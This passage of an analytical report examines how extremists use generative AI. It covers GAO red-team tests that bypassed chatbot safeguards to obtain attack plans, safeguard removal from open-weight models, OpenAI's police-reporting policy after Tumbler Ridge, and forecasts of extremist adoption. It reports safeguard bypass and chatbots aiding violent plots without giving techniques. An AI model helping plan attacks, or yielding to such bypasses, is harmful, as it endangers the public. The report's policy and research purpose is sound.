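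SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* reports the companies' own objections. Meta argued that simulated users do not behave like real ones. OpenAI objected to the use of adversarial tactics to get around its safeguards, but real attackers can use such tactics too. Google and Character.AI pointed to restrictions they had since introduced.

According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO's investigators randomly assigned each platform to a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid, and ran each test once. They triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals and account suspensions, and got past them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

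GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but concludes that the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. This is the report's most interesting claim and its least tested. GAO does not describe a comparison team doing the same task with a search engine, and it concedes that the time needed depends on the user's experience. One run per platform also cannot show which company's safeguards are better, and GAO withheld which platform produced which plan.

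All four companies told GAO they had improved their safeguards since the tests in April. They probably had, but the improvements may not last. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* mentions researchers who claimed to have bypassed a new system's safeguards one day after its release.

### From an answer to an attack

All three tests graded only the answers shown on a screen, so they could not measure whether a reader would have believed an answer, found the materials or gone through with the plan.

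They also tested only part of what a provider can do. A provider can't detect a pattern from a single question. GAO's investigators worked around a suspended account, but if they had been real plotters, the suspension might have been followed by a call to the police. Hadley describes his figures as a lower bound because ordinary users try again after a refusal. That is true of how much information a persistent user can get, but not of harm, because a company could fail a third of his questions and still catch some of the people who asked them.

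A test of practical help also misses chatbots that encourage violence without explaining how to commit it. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the 2019 attack, has built a benchmark for this called Elevate. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the foundation's team tested how 11 chatbots respond when someone brings them a grievance. Such conversations may be closer to how lone actors use chatbots, although a sympathetic reply is harder to grade than a set of instructions.

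### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all the control that the provider of a hosted model has, and it cannot take the file back. According to Hadley, people have stripped the safeguards from large models within days of release, and the altered copies circulate on the same public sites as the originals.

Hadley accepts nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning about terrorists' preference for cheap, simple and available tools, but argues that an altered open-weight model on private hardware meets those criteria almost perfectly. Such a model can also be used unobserved, unlike any commercial chatbot.

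This argument is strong for any capable model that is small enough to run at home, but the largest models are too big. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Hadley calls this a logistics barrier, which disappears when someone with enough computers offers an altered copy as a service. Its users would again be sending their questions to a provider, but perhaps one who does not care what they ask.

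Hadley wants developers of open-weight models to try removing their own safeguards before release and to publish the results. He thinks a capable model whose safeguards are easy to remove may warrant a controlled release or no release, but he does not want to ban open-weight models. He also wants companies that run these models for paying customers to check who is using altered versions at scale. He knows of no major open-weight release that came with a published safeguard-removal test, although he thinks a competent team could do one in a few weeks. Such tests would be well worth doing, but they would do nothing about models already released.

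### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. No extremist organization is known to have been involved, but the case is the clearest public example of an AI provider noticing a future attacker and having to decide what to do.

OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that its automated system had detected the shooter's ChatGPT account and passed it to human reviewers. The company banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because the reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning". The shooter then opened a second account and kept using the chatbot.

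Detection worked, but banning the account did not stop the person. It is unknown whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack eight months later, but it would have given officers a reason to visit the house.

After Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety staff and threatened legislation, the company changed its rules for reporting users to police. It had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts on its criteria and said it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. It also promised to report credible threats even if the user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*.

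The new rules will probably catch more people like the shooter, along with more novelists, angry teenagers and people in despair who would never hurt anyone. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada asks how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that companies should be open about how they make these decisions instead of making more reports to the police.

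The privacy objection is strongest for chatbots because people tell them things they would not post anywhere. Someone who expects a visit from the police may stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have directed him to help. But a company that has read a credible plan to kill children can hardly keep it confidential, and most people would not want it to. The dispute is about the uncertain cases, and outsiders cannot judge how OpenAI handles those without knowing how many there are.

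OpenAI has released one figure, more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline, so it is unclear whether referrals have risen. The company also gave no breakdown, so most of the referrals could be connected with terrorism, or none.

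Other providers' disclosures about extremists are also sparse. ABC News mentions a September 2026 disclosure in which Anthropic reported that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. Several companies must hold records of the accounts they suspended in Nigeria, and those records would be far more informative than a total number of suspensions.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, but the company is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The family of a wounded child has sued OpenAI, so a court may obtain some of the records before the commissioner does.

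### What the law requires

CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest technology law clinic, argues that restricting young people's access to chatbots would not settle the main question of what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

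The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, the main American bill on the subject, would require the Department of Homeland Security to report every year on the threat from terrorist organizations that use generative AI. The House passed it by voice vote in November 2025, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). It was still in a Senate committee by spring 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe*. The bill would place no requirements on AI companies, and its focus on organizations suits groups like Boko Haram better than the lone actors who account for most known Western cases. Still, a yearly assessment that drew on intelligence files could answer questions that researchers cannot.

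An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release and a classified process for testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. American agencies also have testing agreements with the big AI companies that cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Hadley objects that nobody in government plans to test systematically how models respond to a user who wants help with terrorism. His objection is reasonable, since most terrorists use guns, knives and ordinary bombs.

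According to GNET, Jonathan Hall, Britain's terrorism law reviewer, worries about chatbots that extremists build to radicalize people. In 2025 he proposed that the government consider making it a crime to create or possess a program designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. Such a law would fit the antisemitic chatbot that 4chan users made in 2023. It would not cover a general-purpose chatbot that someone misuses, and prosecutors would have to prove what the program was designed for.

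The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice written for them concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so it largely does not cover a chatbot that helps plan a stabbing. The EU's one-hour removal rule for terrorist content largely does not cover this either, because it applies to material that a service makes available to the public, and a chatbot's answer normally goes to one person.

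### Evidence that safeguards change behaviour

A refusal prevents something only if the person gives up. If *r* is the share of dangerous requests that a company refuses, and *g* is the share of refused users who then abandon the idea instead of finding the answer elsewhere, then

share stopped = *r* × *g*

With invented numbers, if a company refuses 60% of such requests and one in ten refused users gives up, it stops 6% of them. Raising its refusal rate to 90% would increase that to 9%. If competitors tightened their safeguards so that four in ten refused users gave up, the company would stop 24% while still refusing only 60%. This is the reasoning behind Juelich's worry about the weakest provider. The three tests all concern the refusal rate (*r*), and nobody seems to have published an estimate of the share of refused users who give up (*g*).

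Police could use seized phones to study what suspects do after a chatbot refuses to help. For each plot that involved a chatbot, they could record whether it ever refused and what the suspect did in the next few days, such as rewording the question, opening another app, searching the web or dropping the subject. These records would underestimate how many people give up after a refusal, because the phones would come from people who got far enough to be arrested.

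AI providers could test different ways of refusing dangerous requests. They cannot ethically give dangerous answers to a random half of their users, but they could randomly give users either a plain refusal or a refusal followed by an attempt to talk about what is wrong. If fewer people in the second group returned to the subject over the next month, companies would have a cheap improvement and the first good evidence that a refusal can do more than delay someone.

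OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). To be useful, the report would have to include how many accounts the company flagged, banned and referred to the police, how many of those referrals the police considered serious, and how many people who later carried out attacks had used ChatGPT without being flagged. The last figure would be embarrassing to publish, but without it a rise in referrals could mean either better detection or more people talking to chatbots about violence.

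The best evidence on whether safeguards limit organizations would come from people who leave Boko Haram from now on. Those who left by 2024 considered refusals and suspensions a nuisance. If later defectors say the group's AI units gave up on whole categories of questions, safeguards are changing what the group can do. If the units switched to open-weight models and continued their work, the companies will have lost the ability to monitor the group and gained very little in return.

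## What earlier forecasts got right, and what to expect next

Governments cannot wait years for defectors to reveal whether safeguards worked, so they rely on forecasts, which have a poor record on terrorism. In *Forecasting Terrorism*, Bakker (2012) reviewed more than sixty forecasts that academics, think tanks and government agencies published between 2000 and 2012. He found that they had little method or theory behind them and were worst at foreseeing big changes in how terrorists operate. Most were more informative about the present than the future.

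### Mass destruction and mass disruption

Brian Jenkins describes in RAND's *Can We Predict Where Terrorists Will Strike Next?* (2017) how analysts went wrong after September 11. Between 1970 and 2001, the death toll in the worst attacks had grown about tenfold every 10 to 15 years, and analysts extended that trend to attacks with tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths. Only biological or nuclear weapons could kill so many people, so they came to presume that terrorists would use them.

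In December 2008, a commission set up by Congress wrote that, unless the world acted decisively, a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "more likely than not" by the end of 2013. Its later report repeated this assessment, including the view that the weapon would more likely be biological (Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, 2010). Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, criticized the prediction, according to the Arms Control Association. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* faulted the commission for writing over 100 pages without explaining how it reached those odds.

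The catastrophe did not happen. Jenkins wrote in 2017 that terrorists had seldom used chemical or biological weapons, had not used them very effectively, and had never used a nuclear weapon. But the commission could still defend its forecast on a technicality, because many definitions of a weapon of mass destruction include any chemical weapon. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) cites a count of 292 chemical terrorism incidents between 1970 and 2015, about six a year, so on that definition the forecast was almost bound to come true. If nothing had happened, the commission could have credited decisive action by the world.

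In May 2009 President Obama warned that terrorism could come from "a few keystrokes on the computer, a weapon of mass disruption", as quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *President Announces Cyber Security Office*. He gave no date or odds, so the warning can't be scored as a forecast. In 2024 Wells found that few of the fears about cyberterrorism had come true, especially those about critical infrastructure. The exceptions were some defaced websites and hacking campaigns by Hamas.

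Wells attributes this partly to a lack of skill and partly to a lack of spectacle. Cyberattacks are so common that another one attracts less attention than a bombing, and a group may struggle to prove that it was responsible. AI has since made lack of skill less of an obstacle, but it has done much less to help groups attract attention or prove responsibility.

### Tools that ordinary people used

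Analysts made the opposite mistake with drones, which they underestimated. Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, whom Broekaert and Clarke quote, admits that he and many others dismissed early concerns. They imagined terrorists flying something like the American Predator, which American aircraft would easily shoot down, but the Islamic State adapted small consumer drones. Jenkins similarly admitted that analysts in an earlier period worried about surface-to-air missiles, which terrorists have rarely used, and missed the internet.

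Livestreaming is one of the few developments that earlier forecasts got right. On 13 June 2016 Larossi Abballa killed a French police officer and his partner at their home in Magnanville, then broadcast on Facebook Live for about 12 minutes while holding their three-year-old son. VOX-Pol's *Future Trends*, by Maura Conway and Joseph Dillon, called this the first time a terrorist had used a livestreaming service in the middle of an attack and predicted that it was "unlikely to be the last". The attackers in Christchurch in 2019 and Buffalo in 2022 also livestreamed.

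Conway and Dillon had already seen one case when they predicted a second, but the reasoning behind such a forecast was sound. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Age of Selfie Jihad* calls Abballa's broadcast "an entirely predictable step", because terrorists had a long record of exploiting new media quickly. Facebook and Twitter were also promoting live video to their users at the time (Lever, 2016, *Live-streaming of attacks a challenge for social media*), and an attacker who already had the app didn't need to buy or learn anything new.

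Cryptocurrency spread among extremists more slowly than analysts had expected, and Wells thinks a key reason was that the public was also slow to adopt it. Some Islamic State provinces now use it, but cash couriers and informal money brokers remain important. Virtual and augmented reality spread even less. Analysts warned through the 2010s and into the 2020s that these tools would give extremists many new capabilities, but Broekaert and Clarke report that this has not happened at scale, although the equipment has become cheaper.

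The best predictor of whether extremists will adopt a tool seems to be how many ordinary people already use it. Popular products are easy to get, companies keep improving them at their own expense, and a sympathizer may have learned to use one long before taking an interest in violence. Consumer drones and livestreaming had these advantages, virtual reality headsets and cryptocurrency mostly did not, and biological weapons had none of them.

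This rule rests on about seven cases, most of which analysts remember because someone was badly wrong about them. It also has exceptions: American white supremacists ran bulletin boards when few households had a modem, and al-Qaeda's supporters released their own encryption program years before the public had good encrypted apps. Public use therefore predicts how widely a tool will spread among extremists better than it predicts who will try it first. It does not predict how much harm will follow. A livestream, for example, gives an attack a larger audience but does little to help the attacker carry it out.

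### The 2018 forecast about AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early attempt to foresee how criminals, terrorists and governments would misuse AI. Its 26 authors considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, that is, by early 2023. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and more common, and to make some new kinds possible.

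They presented their scenarios as plausible uses and said explicitly that they were not "definitive forecasts". The University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, nevertheless described the work as forecasting rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse during the next decade. The year before, Jenkins had warned that people often misread possibilities as forecasts. In the early 1980s he had suggested that terrorists might fly hijacked airliners into large buildings, and he repeated the idea for years, but only as a possibility.

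Brundage and colleagues made forecasts about criminals that have held up well. They expected computers to imitate voices convincingly, and fraudsters now use fake voices. They also thought an attacker might no longer need to speak the victim's language, and AI translation has made that true.

Their record on terrorists is more mixed. They predicted more attacks with commercial drones, which was easy because the Islamic State was already dropping explosives from them. They also raised the possibility that terrorists could use driverless cars to deliver explosives. In 2018 a Finnish security firm claimed to have "concrete evidence" that the Islamic State was considering this, but Broekaert and Clarke say no such attack has happened yet.

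Brundage and colleagues' most important idea was that AI would give unskilled people the abilities of skilled ones. They illustrated it with self-aiming sniper rifles, and their discussion of physical attacks dealt mostly with drones and other robots. Boko Haram's commanders say they got this kind of help by typing questions into a chatbot. The idea was right, but Brundage and colleagues mostly expected a different technology to provide the help. Chatbots do appear in their scenarios, but as a way to deceive victims. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, shortly before the end of the five years their forecast covered.

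Wells's own forecast of March 2024 was also partly right. He correctly predicted that supporters would start with propaganda, but he was wrong to doubt that the leaders of structured organizations would invest in AI. He also thought most terrorists lacked the skill and equipment to build a "terrorist GPT", a chatbot able to recruit people as well as a human could. No group is known to have built one, but a lack of skill and equipment is becoming a weaker explanation. By October 2023 researchers had removed the safeguards from a Meta model for under $200, and in February 2024 Gab launched nearly 100 "uncensored" chatbots, including one imitating Adolf Hitler. Extremists may have little need for a recruiting chatbot while human recruiters remain cheap and easier to trust.

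### Four technologies side by side

The dates in this table are for the best-documented users of each technology, who are jihadists for the first three. The social media dates are for Twitter.

| | Video | Social media | Encryption | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely available | 1980s | 2006 | by 2016, in ordinary apps | 2022 |
| First known extremist use | by the early 1990s | 2011 | by 2007 | by 2023 |
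| Routine use | mid-1990s | 2013–14 | 2015–16, among remote planners | by 2024, in Boko Haram |
| Who led | field commanders | organizations and supporters | al-Qaeda's supporters, then Islamic State planners | supporters in propaganda, trainers and commanders in Nigeria |
| Main constraint | people with cameras near the fighting | keeping accounts and followers | distrust and mistakes | shortage of skilled users |
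| Main countermeasure | hash matching, once videos went online | suspension | informants and undercover agents | refusals, monitoring and account bans |

Extremists' use of generative AI for propaganda fits the older pattern. Volunteers have done most of the propaganda work, as they did on Twitter. Suspicion of the companies behind the tools has caused arguments but deterred few people from using them, as it did with encrypted apps.

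Generative AI has spread faster than videotape or Twitter did. Jihadists took about a decade to make videotape routine and seven or eight years to do the same with Twitter, but Boko Haram's units seem to have made chatbots routine within two years. Public use also grew quickly. Twitter had 284 million monthly users eight years after it opened, whereas some AI companies were reporting hundreds of millions of users less than three years after ChatGPT's release. If public use is the best predictor, generative AI should spread among extremists at least as widely as social media did.

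The bigger difference is that generative AI gives advice. Video, social media and encrypted apps carry messages between people, so a group with nothing useful to say gains little from them. A chatbot can supply knowledge that nobody in the group has. The closest precedents are foreign trainers and remote planners, who were always few. The history of communication technology therefore helps predict how fast extremists will adopt AI, but it is a poor guide to how AI's advice will affect their attacks.

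Hosted models also improve without any effort by the group. An AI unit with the same staff and subscriptions gets a more capable model to consult every few months, whereas a camera that Khattab's men carried in Chechnya was no better a year later.

### Broekaert and Clarke's forecast

Broekaert and Clarke's forecast, written in spring 2026, covers the Islamic State and other Salafi-jihadists, but not the far right. They base it on what the Islamic State's supporters had done so far and on the shift from chatbots to AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They say it covers both the next 12 months and the longer term, but they give a time for only a few items.

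| What they expect | Likelihood | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents help run large bot networks that spread propaganda | highly likely | no date |
| Messages adapted to particular audiences | likely | near term |
| Microtargeting, which uses personal data to reach tiny groups | "likely" in one place, "highly likely" in another | longer term |
| More capable chatbots that speak for the group | plausible, increasingly likely | as tools mature |
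| More Islamic State-inspired attackers take advice from ordinary chatbots | almost certain | no date |
| Drone techniques from the war in Ukraine reach Islamic State provinces | likely | no date |
| Supporters manipulate other people's AI systems | distinct possibility | once their skills improve |

Extremists look highly likely to attempt bot networks, but it is much less certain that these would reach a large audience. The Islamic State already favors automation. A study quoted by Broekaert and Clarke found that its Telegram bots were standing in for human operatives and connecting people with the movement. Adam Hadley thought in July 2025 that terrorists using agents to create tens of thousands of accounts was "not so far away". But Broekaert and Clarke concede that platforms have become good at finding bot networks. In 2017, Twitter was already closing most terrorist accounts before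 their first post. Even ten thousand accounts would reach nobody if they had no followers.

Tailored messaging is the propaganda forecast most likely to come true. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State have fitted their message to local grievances for decades, and AI makes this easier in more languages. Microtargeting of individuals is more doubtful. Brundage and colleagues imagined it in 2018, but nobody seems to have documented an extremist group doing it since. Broekaert and Clarke cite studies that found it effective in politics, but in the large British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal information added very little to the messages' persuasive effect.

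Broekaert and Clarke also expect supporters to use AI to identify people who might be vulnerable to recruitment. This is more worrying than the wording of the messages. Remote planners were few and had to find sympathizers one by one. An AI agent that searched for lonely, angry teenagers would remove that limit, although it would need accounts on platforms that are trying to keep it out.

The forecast about advice to attackers will almost certainly come true, partly because more young attackers will use chatbots if more young people do each year. Broekaert and Clarke suggest that handing mundane tasks to AI would leave terrorists more time for plotting, which could lead to more successful attacks. This is possible, but most lone actors lack skill, nerve and friends rather than time. Broekaert and Clarke also think much depends on whether supporters find private chatbots that they like, since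 those would leave the police fewer clues. Countermeasures may also develop. Throughline, a contractor that directs AI companies' distressed users to crisis support, announced in April 2026 that it would offer similar help to people who show signs of radicalization.

Drone techniques will probably spread from Ukraine, since fighters, videos and parts all cross borders. Broekaert and Clarke expect Islamic State branches to borrow pieces of the technology behind Ukraine's AI-assisted drones, but not to match them. They also give the best argument against their forecast, which is that simple drones flown by a person may give terrorists better value.

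The forecast says "highly likely" instead of giving a numerical probability, and it sets no deadline, so it can never fail. A forecast of "a 90% chance that by April 2027 a large platform will attribute a network of at least 1,000 AI-run accounts to Islamic State supporters" could fail, and researchers could learn from the failure.

Broekaert and Clarke also appear to have missed a use of AI that had already begun. They described AI use as clustering around pictures, translation and basic planning ideas, and they found no proof that the more ambitious uses supporters discussed online had led to attacks. A few months later, Juelich published former Boko Haram members' accounts of AI units that had been advising commanders since about 2024. Bakker's criticism applies here in a modified form, because Broekaert and Clarke projected forward only the part of the present that outsiders could see.

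### Black swans

Broekaert and Clarke add that the worst event may be one that nobody has forecast. They borrow Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term "black swan" for an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact and looks explainable afterwards. Their examples of "gray swans", disasters that are foreseeable but unlikely, include a swarm of dozens or hundreds of attack drones and a mass-casualty attack with an AI-optimized chemical or biological weapon.

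September 11 is their model black swan, but it may not meet their own definition. Jenkins had described something like it about twenty years earlier, and in 1972 hijackers had threatened to crash a plane into the nuclear facilities at Oak Ridge. People had thought of the idea but had given it too little weight. If even September 11 was a gray swan, it is more useful to ask which of the AI scenarios already described deserve more attention.

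The caveat also protects the forecasters from being proved wrong, since an unpredicted catastrophe would confirm it and a quiet decade would not refute it. It still supports their practical advice to stress-test defences against unlikely but plausible attacks and to stop assuming that terrorists will use a technology as armies do. The mistake about drones is a good reason to follow that advice.

### Signs to watch

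The earliest signs will probably come from supporters' chat servers. Broekaert and Clarke found that users there proposed ways to use AI in attacks much more often than they showed that they had made any work. Adoption is ahead of the forecast if users start reporting results and correcting one another's mistakes, and behind it if newcomers are still asking in 2027 which chatbot is safe. Routine discussion of locally run models would be a particularly bad sign, because supporters who moved to them would soon disappear from AI companies' records.

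The organization's official media would show whether it is following its supporters in adopting AI. Broekaert and Clarke think ISKP's classes for propagandists will very probably include AI. Guidance on AI in al-Naba would be a stronger sign, because the newspaper publishes the central leadership's positions. Another withdrawn ruling, or silence from every branch except ISKP, would suggest that the organization is not following its supporters.

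The most informative sign of how extremist organizations use AI for attacks would be a second organization with trainers and AI units like Boko Haram's. Defectors from the Islamic State's branches in Somalia or the Sahel could describe such units, or soldiers could find their laptops. If several groups turn out to have had AI units by 2026, analysts will have underestimated organized adoption again. Boko Haram will look like an exception if researchers interview enough well-placed defectors from other affiliates and hear of no similar units.

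Arrests will be the most visible sign of adoption and the easiest to misread, because so many people now use chatbots. A more useful measure is the gap in use between plotters and other people their age. It would be a real change if plotters used private models unknown to their classmates, or if untrained attackers regularly managed things that used to take a group.
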